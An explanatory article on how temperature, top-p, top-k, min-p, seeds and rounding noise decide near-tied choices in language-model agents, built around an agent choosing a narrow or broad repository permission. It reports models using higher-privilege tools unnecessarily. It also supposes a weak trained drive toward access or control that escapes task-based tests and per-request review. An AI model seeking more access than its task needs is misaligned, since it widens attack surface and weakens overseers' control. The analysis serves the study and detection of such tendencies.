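# How sampling and numerical noise settle near-ties in language-model agents

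## Scores, choices and near-ties

A language model continues text by using everything written so far to score each item that could come next. A simple rule then picks one. When two items score almost the same, the pick can depend on things that have little to do with the text, such as a random draw, a rounding error, or the order in which someone listed the options. This hardly matters in ordinary prose, but an agent's output operates software, so a single pick may decide which file the agent deletes or how much access it asks for.

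### From scores to text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often more than 100,000. At every step the network condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers, h, and a final layer turns h into one score per vocabulary entry. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) writes this last step as z = Wh + b, where W and b are numbers learned in training. The scores z are called logits. They can be negative and need not sum to a particular total, and a single logit means little unless it is compared with the others.

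The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. For token i,

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentials are always positive and the division makes the results sum to one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) has a homely example, a sentence that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" and could go on with "eggs" or "butter". Suppose "eggs" has a logit of 5.1, "butter" 5.0 and "milk" 2.0, and every other word scores too low to count. (These numbers are invented.) The exponentials are about 164, 148 and 7, so the probabilities come to 51%, 46% and 2%.

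Greedy decoding always chooses the highest-scored token, here "eggs". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them, so "butter" comes up nearly as often as "eggs". *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats greedy search and sampling as building blocks for more elaborate methods. Whatever the rule, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text until it reaches a stop token or a length limit (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). Each chosen token therefore becomes part of the input for every later choice, so a recipe continues differently after "butter" than after "eggs".

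### How tokens become decisions

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents as language models that use tools in a loop and respond to the results. Bolin (2026) explains this loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The surrounding software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates tokens. If these form a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the software runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user with no further tool call, which may take hundreds of iterations for one request.

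The model often writes out reasoning between tool calls. *ReAct* (2022) introduced this pattern and distinguished reasoning, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from actions, which change it or bring back information from it. Most tokens in an agent's output therefore don't directly select an action, but a few do. If the names of two tools begin with different tokens, the first token of the name determines which tool the software will run.

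### The gap

Take two options, A and B, that the model can name with one token each. Their softmax probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second:

p(A) / p(B) = exp(z(A) − z(B)).

The left side is the odds of A against B. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds, and these equal z(A) − z(B), the difference between the logits. When A and B are the two leading candidates, this difference is the gap, g. Adding ten to every logit leaves g alone, and so does any change to the score of "milk". A third token can take probability away from both options but it cannot alter the odds between them. If A and B are the only serious contenders, then

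p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A about 73%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists have used the softmax formula for half a century to describe human choices. Economists treat each option as having a fixed utility plus a random shock, and assume that the person picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster show that softmax sampling gives exactly the same choice frequencies as adding an independent random shock from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the highest result. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open model's logits directly.

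A near-tie is a choice whose gap is small relative to the noise that acts on it. Given the equivalence, sampling at a temperature of one acts on the gap like the difference between two such shocks, which has a standard deviation of about 1.8. A gap of 0.1 is therefore a near-tie for sampling. Rounding errors are usually much smaller than 1.8, so the same gap can be too large for them to reverse.

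Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two leading tokens at 2.6 million positions in answers to mathematics and science questions. Three open models of three to eight billion parameters wrote the answers. The researchers calculated the gaps from stored log-probabilities, which works because the softmax denominator cancels. The median gap ranged from 4 to 19 depending on the model, so the runner-up has almost no chance at a typical position. About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, which would be about ten in a 1,000-token answer, and roughly one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in reasoning models the two leading tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, but given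 the medians above, this probably describes a minority of positions. Neither measurement covers agents choosing between tools, and many of the small gaps may be between words with similar meanings, such as "so" and "thus".

### A narrow permission and a broad one

A small gap can also fall on a decision, as when a user asks an agent to correct a typo in a file in a code repository. The agent must first request either a narrow permission, which covers that repository, or a broad one, which covers every repository the user can reach. Both are sufficient and take the same time, and the instructions do not specify which to request. At the token where the agent names its choice, the logit for "broad" is 0.1 higher than the logit for "narrow", and all other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the odds of "broad" over "narrow" are exp(0.1), or about 1.105 to 1, so the agent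 requests the broad permission about 52.5% of the time.

According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent on the code-hosting service GitHub that holds one common type of broad credential can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. The extra authority doesn't help the agent fix the typo, but an attacker could exploit it by planting a hostile instruction in a file that the agent later reads.

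Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a test close to this example. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios gives an agent six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher, and any one of them can do the job alone. Two judge models checked this, and human reviewers then discarded the doubtful cases. Six of the eleven models tested used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

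These percentages cannot be converted into gaps. The measure counts any unnecessary use within five turns, and the test deliberately made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with errors such as lost connections, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model was evenly balanced when it first chose. The results do show that the situation in the example arises in practice and that models behave very differently in it.

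### Three things that look like a tie

An agent that picks the broad permission about half the time could be in any of three conditions. It helps to write the gap in a context x as

g(x) = b + c(x).

The context is everything in the prompt that should not affect the choice, including the wording, the order of the options and the record of earlier steps. The constant b is the part of the gap that stays the same across all contexts, and c(x) is the part that varies with the context and averages zero. "Preference" here means only a regularity in the scores, with no claim about what, if anything, the model feels.

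Under true indifference, b is zero and c(x) is small everywhere. Under a weak preference, c(x) is also small but b is not quite zero. In the running example, b is 0.1 in favour of the broad permission, regardless of the repository or the user's phrasing. In the remaining condition, the agent has a strong preference that depends on the context. For example, if c(x) is +3 in half of all contexts and −3 in the other half, the agent takes the broad permission 95% of the time in the first half and 5% in the second. Almost none of these choices are close, but someone who pooled the runs would count 50% and report a tie.

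In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2's behavior was consistent with strong dependence on context. It chose a higher-privilege tool straight away in only 5 scenarios. In 13 more it did so after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in another 35 after trying two. The errors in between were temporary and unrelated to privileges, so they gave the model no better reason to use the higher-privilege tool. Calling the model "slightly inclined to broad access" would average over its quite different situations before and after an error.

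The order of the options can produce the same confusion, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes GPT-4o choosing between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" every time, even after the experimenters swapped the two, and when they lowered the sum it consistently picked the car. The paper interprets "always A" as a learned way of representing indifference when the answer format has no option for it. Buchanan and Foster, who had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with a single token, treat the same kind of behaviour as a defect, because labels for identical options should receive equal probability and often did not. In their data the models ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of a preference shifted with an option's position in the menu or when a clearly inferior third portfolio was added. These shifts affected the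 choices only when the models were nearly indifferent.

Which account is right matters little for telling the three conditions apart. On either account, the logits for the tokens "A" and "B" can differ widely even when there is no difference between the options they label, so inferring a preference from the logits requires averaging over both orders of the options first.

Some evidence suggests that stable preferences are common in simple comparisons. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to the pairwise choices of seven recent models in each of four subject areas, and the rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. No fixed ranking could have done so well if context had decided most of those choices. But this accuracy depends mostly on pairs that are far apart, so a preference as weak as the one in the example would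 barely affect it.

Most agents write before they choose, a step that Buchanan and Foster's single-token format also leaves out. A token-level near-tie is a small gap at one position in the text, whereas a decision-level near-tie is an action the agent takes in roughly half of repeated runs. A decision-level near-tie can occur without a small gap at the moment of choice, because the reasoning the model has just written may already favor one action.

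### Why a small preference could matter

What settles the choice in a case like the two permissions, and what happens to a weak preference when noise settles it? One intuition is that a preference of 0.1 is too small to matter against noise of 1.8. Another is that it matters over many choices, because it always favours the same option, while the noise favours neither and cancels out.

The second half of the question matters most for a drive that affects choices only where the main objective leaves options open. The standard example is a slight preference for access, resources or control. Training could plausibly produce this preference. If extra access often helped to finish tasks, rewarding finished tasks could add a little to the score of whichever option brings more access, without any plan behind it. This addition has almost no effect when the task itself favours one option. Suppose an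 agent is choosing between a narrow and a broad permission, and the narrow one scores 4 higher for the task. The agent picks the broad one in 1.8% of runs, and adding 0.1 to its score raises that to 2.0%. When the task is neutral, the same addition raises the broad permission's share from 50% to 52.5%, a shift about thirteen times as large.

A test of whether the agent does its job would therefore mostly miss the drive, because such tests concentrate on cases where one option is better. Over 1,000 neutral choices, the drive would account for about 25 additional broad permissions. The agent would have been free to request each of these, and each would have got the work done, so examining the agent's requests one at a time would not reveal which 25 the drive had caused.

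## How temperature turns a small gap into a choice frequency

With a gap of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the agent in the permission example requests the broad permission in 52.5% of runs. With the same model scores, it does so in 51.2% of runs at a temperature of 2 and in 99.3% at 0.02.

### The two-option formula

Temperature, written T, is a positive number by which the sampling software divides every logit before it applies the softmax function. The division scales all differences between logits by the same factor, so a gap of g becomes g/T. For two serious contenders the formula is then

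p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)),

where p is the share of runs in which the model picks the higher-scored option. Only the ratio of gap to temperature matters: a gap of 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1 gives the same frequency as a gap of 1 at a temperature of 1.

A simpler formula is good enough for small gaps. The slope of the curve, as g changes, is p(1 − p)/T. At even odds this equals 1/(4T), so close to even odds

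p ≈ 1/2 + g/(4T).

The second term, the tilt, is how far a weak preference moves the frequency of a choice from even odds. In the running example at a temperature of 1, the tilt is 0.1/4, or 2.5 percentage points. Halving the temperature doubles the tilt.

| Temperature | Scaled gap (g/T) | Odds of broad over narrow | Share of broad, exact | Share of broad, small-gap formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
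| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 to 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.22 to 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88.1% | 100% |
| approaching 0 | grows without limit | grow without limit | approaches 100% | fails |

The small-gap formula works well while the gap is less than about half the temperature. Beyond that it overshoots, because it is a straight line and the actual probability levels off towards 100%. The table also shows that, with a gap of 0.1, the temperature must fall to about 0.034 before the agent requests the broad permission 95% of the time. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding.

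High temperatures cause a different problem, because they shift probability from the two options to other tokens. Suppose that 100,000 other tokens each score 15 below "narrow". At a temperature of 1 they share about 1.4% of the probability. At a temperature of 2 they share about 96%, and the agent mostly produces nonsense. The odds of "broad" over "narrow" still follow the formula, but the agent rarely picks either word.

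### Sampling as adding noise

Buchanan and Foster's equivalence between softmax sampling and independent Gumbel shocks also holds at other temperatures, and it makes the effect of temperature easier to see. As a recipe for picking a token it goes by the name of the Gumbel-max method:

1. Divide each logit by T.
2. For each token, draw a random number U between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and convert it to G = −ln(−ln U). Numbers made this way follow the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians also use for extremes such as the highest flood of a year.
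3. Add each token's G to its scaled logit.
4. Pick the token with the largest total.

In the running example, "broad" has a logit of 0.1 and "narrow" has a logit of 0. If the software draws 0.30 for "broad" and 0.60 for "narrow", these convert to −0.19 and 0.67. At a temperature of 1, the totals are −0.09 and 0.67, so "narrow" is chosen despite its lower logit. At a temperature of 0.1, the scaled logit of "broad" is 1 and its total is 0.81, so "broad" is chosen with the same two draws. For this pair of draws, the choice switches at a temperature of about 0.117.

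This procedure reproduces the softmax probabilities because the quantity −ln U behaves like a random waiting time, such as the time until a Geiger counter next clicks. Picking the largest total is the same as picking the smallest value of −ln U divided by exp(z/T), where z is the token's logit. This is as if each token had a counter that clicks at random, at an average rate of exp(z/T), and the token whose counter clicks first is chosen. A counter with twice the rate of another is twice as likely to click first, so each token's chance of being chosen is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

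Each Gumbel draw has a variance of π²/6. In a choice between two options, the noise is the difference between their draws. Variances of independent draws add, so this difference has a variance of π²/3 and a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. This noise is added to the scaled gap, g/T. Multiplying every total by T doesn't change which option has the largest total, and it returns the comparison to the original logit units, where the gap is g and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81T.

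Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the noise but leaves the scores unchanged. In the example, the standard deviation of the noise is 18 times the gap at a temperature of 1, less than twice the gap at 0.1, and slightly smaller than the gap at 0.05. When the gap equals one standard deviation of the noise, sampling picks the leading option about 86% of the time, whatever the temperature. Whether a choice is a near-tie for sampling thus depends on the temperature as well as the model. A gap of 0.1 is a near-tie at a temperature of 1, but at 0.01 sampling picks the runner-up only about once in 22,000 runs.

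### Luce, McFadden and human choice

Softmax has the same form as a choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Luce began with an axiom under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. It follows that each option can be given a positive weight, and that a person chooses an option with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights. In softmax, the weight is exp(z/T).

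The economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula from a random-utility model in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1974). In this model, each option's utility includes a Gumbel-distributed shock, which is the part of the option's appeal that the researcher cannot explain from measured characteristics.

McFadden's random term can stand for whatever the researcher failed to observe about a person who may have had good reasons for the choice. A language model's sampler instead uses actual random numbers from a distribution its designers chose. Luce's axiom holds exactly for tokens once the network has computed the logits, but it may not hold for an agent choosing among tools. Adding a third tool to the agent's menu changes the prompt, and the network may then compute different logits for the first two. Buchanan and Foster saw this happen when they added a clearly inferior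 portfolio.

Economists who observe only choices can estimate only the ratio of the utilities to the noise, so they fix the size of the noise by convention. Similarly, an observer who sees an agent request broad access in 73% of runs can infer only that g/T is about 1. The gap could be 1 at a temperature of 1, or 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1, and more runs at the same setting would not distinguish the two.

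### What temperature does to a preference

If g is positive, p is above one half at every temperature, and if g is zero, p is exactly one half at every temperature above zero. Temperature therefore changes how likely the agent is to choose the option it prefers, but it cannot create, remove or reverse the preference. In the example, the agent looks committed to broad access at a temperature of 0.02 and indifferent at 2, where it chooses broad access 51.2% of the time, though even that small excess over half adds up over enough choices.

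Lowering the temperature makes a weak preference show more strongly only in near-ties. In the earlier case, where the task favours the narrow permission by 4 and a weak preference adds 0.1 to the broad one, this addition raises the share of broad requests by only about 0.18 percentage points at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it raises the share from 0.034% to 0.041%, which is one extra broad request in about 13,500 runs. At 2 it raises the share from 11.9% to 12.5%, three times the effect at a temperature of 1. When the task strongly favours one option, a somewhat higher temperature makes the other option less rare, so a weak preference for that option changes the outcome of more runs.

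Temperature can also help separate the three conditions that look like a tie. As T falls, an agent with a weak preference moves steadily away from 50%, while a truly indifferent agent stays close to it. An agent whose strong preference reverses between two equally common contexts also stays at 50% across the pooled runs, but its choices within each context become even more lopsided. This test requires control of the temperature, and it works most cleanly when the choice is a single token. If the agent writes out reasoning before it chooses, temperature affects that reasoning too, which can change the gap itself.

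### Who sets the temperature in late 2026

Developers who wanted steadier choices could once lower the temperature, but several of the leading hosted models no longer allow it. Some providers reject requests to lower it, and others accept them but ignore the setting.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says requests must leave out the temperature unless the developer has set "reasoning effort", which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, so developers can apparently set the temperature on these models by turning reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not offer it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists levels from "low" to "max". LiteLLM, a company whose software passes requests on to many providers, warns that older versions of its software forward the temperature to Astra and that OpenAI then refuses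 the request.

Anthropic has similar limits. In the support thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor acknowledged that its widely used programming agent was failing with Claude Opus 4.7 on Amazon's hosting service. The agent was still sending a temperature, which the model no longer accepted. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 5's restrictions on sampling settings unchanged in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to LiteLLM, Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. Developers can't get the setting back by switching off this model's reasoning, because trying to do so also returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

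Google ignores the temperature in requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error in future generations if a request sets it. The migration checklist in Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* also tells developers to remove the setting. Previously, Google only advised against changing it. Google Cloud strongly recommended the default of 1.0 for Gemini 3 because, it said, the model's reasoning was optimised for that value and lower ones could cause loops or worse answers. Google Cloud's reference page *Gemini 3.6 Flash* still lists the default as 1.0, but developers can no longer change it.

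DeepSeek also ignores the temperature setting without an error when its thinking mode is on, which is the default. DeepSeek's *思考模式* ("Thinking Mode") explains that this keeps existing software working. However, DeepSeek releases the weights of some of its models, and other companies host them under their own rules. For example, NVIDIA gives a sample request for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that switches thinking off and sets a temperature of 1. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can choose any temperature, with or without reasoning, because the division by T happens after the network has produced its logits.

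A setting that the provider silently ignores is easier to misread than one that causes an error. Suppose a developer builds the permission agent on Gemini 3.6 Flash and sets the temperature to zero, expecting greedy decoding, but Google applies 1.0 instead. If the gap is 0.1, the agent still requests each permission about half the time, and the developer may attribute the variation to something else.

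The same uncertainty affects research. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems in four versions each. Each model answered every version five times at a requested temperature of zero, and its answer changed an average of 0.6 to 0.7 times across the five attempts. Akimitsu reached all the models through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to providers. For at least one model, Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the temperature as ignored. Some of the variation may therefore come from ordinary sampling at a provider's default temperature and some from rounding, and we cannot tell from the repeated answers alone how much comes from each. Answers changed more often in reasoning models than in models without a reasoning mode, but that would fit either explanation, since longer outputs also give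 rounding more chances to affect the answer.

Developers who can't set the temperature can still change the gap. To make outputs more deterministic, Google now recommends putting explicit rules in the system instruction, the standing text that precedes a user's request. In the formula, this means increasing g instead of lowering T. If the instruction "request the narrowest permission that suffices" adds 4 to the logit of "narrow", the share of broad requests at a temperature of 1 falls from 52.5% to 2.0%. This only works for choices that the developer has foreseen. A near-tie that no rule covers keeps its small gap and is sampled at whatever temperature the provider uses.

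Outside testers also lose access to token log-probabilities, because OpenAI has developers remove the options that return them whenever a GPT-6 model is reasoning. A tester of GPT-6 Astra therefore cannot read the gap or vary the temperature to expose it, and has to count choices over repeated runs. Those counts give the ratio of the gap to the temperature, g/T, at a temperature the tester did not set.

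### What a fixed seed fixes

Many systems let the user fix a seed, with or without fixing the temperature. Computers usually produce the random numbers for sampling with a deterministic algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, so if the logits and the sampling software are also the same, the model writes the same text every time.

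In the Gumbel-max picture, fixing the seed freezes one set of draws but does not reduce the noise. With the draws from the earlier example, the agent would request the narrow permission on every run at a temperature of 1, although its logits lean slightly towards the broad one. About 52.5% of all seeds would produce a broad request. A hundred runs with one seed would repeat the same observation and give a broad-request rate of either 0% or 100%, so the tester has to vary the seed to find the real frequency.

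Two runs with the same seed use the same random draws, but a rounding difference can still change the logits and slightly shift the gap. If two options are nearly tied, a shift of size d changes the sampled token with a probability of about d/(4T), by the same reasoning that gave the tilt. At a temperature of 1, a shift of 0.01 would change the choice for about one seed in 400. Once one token differs, the two texts diverge and every later draw is applied to different logits.

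An agent's runs can also differ because of the outside world: if a tool returns the current time or a search engine reorders its results, the prompt changes and the old seed no longer reproduces the old run. Moving to other software can also change the run, even with identical logits, because programs turn random numbers into tokens in different ways. One common method lays the token probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token where a single random number lands. It gives the same frequencies as the Gumbel-max method but can give a different token for the same seed.

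The effect of a seed also depends on the temperature. NVIDIA's sample request sets a seed of 42 and a temperature of 1, so the seed determines which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen. A sample in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, written for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash, sets a seed of 5 and a temperature of 0. If the software implements a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding, it makes no random draw and the seed has no effect.

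## How top-p truncation keeps or removes a near-equal option

Temperature rescales the scores but never gives a token zero probability. Many systems therefore also use truncation, which discards the least likely tokens before the random draw. If both options in a near-tie remain after truncation, their relative odds stay the same. If only one remains, the agent cannot pick the other at that position, however many times it runs.

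Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced the best-known form, top-p truncation or nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue passages of text. The model repeated itself when they searched for the most probable continuation and drifted into nonsense when they sampled from the full distribution. They blamed the nonsense on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but too likely as a group. In the earlier example, 100,000 such tokens shared 1.4% of the probability at a temperature of 1. If every position had a tail like that, a 200-token passage would have a 94% chance of containing at least one tail token.

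Top-p truncation works as follows:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Go down the list, keeping a running total of the probabilities.
3. Stop at the first token that brings the total to p or more. Keep that token and all those above it, and set the rest to zero.
4. Divide each surviving probability by the survivors' total, so that they sum to one again.
5. Draw a token at random from the survivors.

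Step 4 divides each remaining token's probability by the same number, so the odds between any two remaining tokens don't change. Starting from the least likely token, top-p discards as many tokens as it can without discarding more than 1 − p of the total probability. A top-p of 0.9 can discard up to 10%, and a top-p of 1 discards nothing.

### Two close options

Suppose one token has a probability of 48%, another has 46%, and many others share the remaining 6%. With a top-p of 0.9, the running total is 48% after the first token and 94% after the second, so both are kept. Their probabilities rise to 51.1% and 48.9% once the others are removed, and the sampler still chooses between them at random.

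With a top-p of 0.45, the leading option reaches the threshold by itself, so truncation removes all the others. The agent then always chooses the leader at this position, as it would under greedy decoding, even though the lead is only two points.

In the permission example, where "broad" has 52.5%, any top-p up to 0.525 makes the agent request the broad permission every time. Any higher value leaves the choice as it was. More generally, if two options share all the probability and p is above one half, the runner-up survives as long as

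g < T ln(p/(1 − p)).

At a temperature of 1, top-p truncation removes the less likely of two options once the gap between their logits reaches 2.2 for a top-p of 0.9, or 2.9 for 0.95. A gap of 0.1 is far below either limit, so truncation keeps both options and sampling chooses between them. The limit shrinks to zero as p falls to one half, and at or below one half, any lead is enough to remove the other option.

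### Several close options

Truncation can have a larger effect than this when there are many close options. Suppose five options have probabilities of 21%, 20.5%, 20%, 19.5% and 19%, and top-p is 0.8. The first four add up to 81%, so the rule removes the fifth, even though it is only half a percentage point below the fourth. The remaining four then have between 24% and 26% each. At a temperature of 1, the removed option's logit is only 0.1 below the leader's, the same gap as between the two permissions.

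Truncation can magnify the effect of a weak preference. If something adds 0.03 to the last option's logit, that option overtakes the fourth and survives in its place, so its share of runs rises from zero to 24%. Without truncation, the same addition would have raised its share from 19% to about 19.5%.

Top-p removes one of several near-equal options only when p is fairly low or the list is long. With n exactly equal options, it removes at least one once n reaches 1/(1 − p), which is five options at p = 0.8, ten at 0.9 and twenty at 0.95. An agent choosing among six equally likely tools would lose one of them at 0.8 but none at 0.9. An agent choosing which of thirty equally likely files to open would lose one even at 0.95.

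Removing the lower-ranked options should generally make an agent choose its top-ranked ones more often. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters for agents, though *BiasBusters* (2025) found that GPT-3.5's bias towards particular tools barely changed with top-p, measuring about 0.346 at a top-p of 0.7 and 0.340 at 1.0.

### A rare action

Suppose the usual action has a probability of 97% and a rare one has 3%. With a top-p of 0.95, the usual action passes the threshold alone, so the sampler never picks the rare one, even in a million runs. Without truncation, the rare action would appear about 30 times in 1,000 runs.

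Default settings differ enough to produce this contrast between models. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) ran agents on GPT-5.2 and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and lists a default top-p of 1 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Gemini. If both models had assigned some action a probability of 3% after temperature scaling, only the GPT-5.2 agents could have taken it. A tester who counted actions might have concluded that the Gemini model had no tendency to take that action, even though both models scored it the same and only the top-p setting differed.

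Top-p truncation also stops a weak preference from affecting lopsided choices. In the earlier case, where the task favoured the narrow permission by 4, a top-p of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 removes the broad permission, with or without the extra 0.1 in its favour.

The tendency is still present in the logits, but a tester who can only watch the finished agent can't find it. vLLM, a widely used open program for running models, by default returns log-probabilities computed from the original logits, before it applies temperature or truncation. A tester who can request them would see the 3% that would never show up in repeated runs. A tester who controls the sampler can also set top-p to 1 and count again.

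Top-p acts on one token at a time, so it can keep a rare action that depends on several moderately unlikely tokens, even at a setting that would remove a single token with the same overall probability. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it writes two particular tokens, each with a probability of about 17% when its turn comes. The action then occurs in about 3% of runs. A top-p of 0.95 would remove a single 3% token if the alternative had the other 97%, but it keeps both of these tokens because the leading alternative has only 83% at each position.

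### Top-k and min-p

Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities as top-p does. Holtzman and colleagues objected to using a fixed number because a small k removes good words when dozens would fit, while a large k keeps bad words and raises their probability when only one or two would fit. For an agent with a handful of options, a k of about 40 doesn't affect a near-tie, and it also keeps an action with a 3% probability. A k of 4 would remove the least probable of five close options, and a k of 1 is the same as greedy decoding.

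Min-p truncation keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the leader's. In an example from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, min-p is 0.05 and the leader has 90%, so the threshold is 4.5%. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) presents this as a way to remove more tokens when the model is confident and fewer when it is not. At a temperature of 1, a min-p of 0.05 keeps tokens whose logits are within about 3.0 of the leader's. All five close options survive because the leader has 21%, which puts the threshold at about 1%. The 3% action is removed because the leader has 97%, which puts the threshold at 4.85%. At ordinary settings, min-p can therefore remove a rare option but not a near-equal one.

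*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) also describes ε-sampling, which keeps tokens above a fixed probability, regardless of the most likely token's probability. A 1% threshold, for example, would keep the five close options and the 3% action.

### Temperature before or after the cut

Temperature changes the probabilities that top-p adds up, so the order of the two operations can affect which options survive. vLLM applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. The guide *Sampling parameters*, which covers another program, also puts temperature before truncation. By default, llama.cpp instead applies top-k, top-p and min-p in that order and temperature last, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page.

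Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give invented scores for a customer-support agent that make the difference easy to calculate. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. With a top-p of 0.8, the two orders give these results at other temperatures:

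| Temperature | Order | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Temperature first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Truncation first | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Temperature first | 49.1% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 2 | Truncation first | 64.0% | 36.0% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 2, the agent asks a clarifying question in almost a quarter of runs when temperature and top-p are applied in one order, and never in the other. A developer who moves a model from vLLM to llama.cpp with the same settings could therefore change which actions are possible. At a temperature of 1, the order has no effect because dividing the logits by 1 leaves them unchanged.

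Whether an option survives also depends on the software's default settings. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp lists a default temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40, top-p of 0.95 and min-p of 0.05. An older llama.cpp README lists 0.9 for top-p and 0.1 for min-p, and warns that defaults change often. An option with a 6% probability against a leader at 94% would survive the newer values but not the older ones.

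Some methods use the logits to choose which tokens to keep, in a way that temperature cannot affect. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest. Dividing every logit by the temperature T scales the distances and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the same tokens are kept. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) builds on this property by selecting the candidates before temperature changes their probabilities. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) cuts the sorted logits at a steep drop, giving more weight to drops near the top. If every other token scored far below the close options, this rule would be unlikely to separate the fourth and fifth of them, whose logits differ by 0.026.

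### Options at the cut-off

Top-p truncation either removes an option entirely or keeps it with a slightly higher probability. A very small change in the logits can therefore add or remove an option close to the cut-off. For example, with two options and a top-p of 0.95, only the leader is kept if its probability is 95.001%. If its probability is 94.999%, the runner-up is kept too and is sampled 5% of the time. The logit gaps in these two cases differ by only about 0.0004. Without truncation, a shift of that size would change the sampled token for about one seed in 50,000, but here it does so for about one in 20.

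A tiny change can also swap two options on either side of the cut. If the fourth and fifth of the close options differed by 0.0004 instead of 0.026, a shift slightly larger than 0.0004 would reverse their order. The fourth option's probability would fall from 24% to zero, and the fifth's would rise from zero to 24%. *Stochastic CHAOS* explains that such shifts arise because hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and rounding then produces slightly different sums.

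In the plain PyTorch version of vLLM's code, top-k keeps every token whose logit equals that of the kth-ranked token, so more than k can survive. Top-p works by position in the sorted list, so it can remove one of two tokens with identical scores. The sorting routine then determines which option the agent can still choose.

Top-p truncation removes some numerical noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) recorded how token probabilities varied over 50 repeated runs on several kinds of chip, and most of the tokens it tracked had probabilities close to zero. The paper first suggests that top-p could reduce the effects of this variation by discarding such tokens, but qualifies the suggestion after comparing the variation with each token's probability. Discarding low-probability tokens does not steady a choice between options at 48% and 46%, because both survive truncation and any shift in their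 logits still affects the draw.

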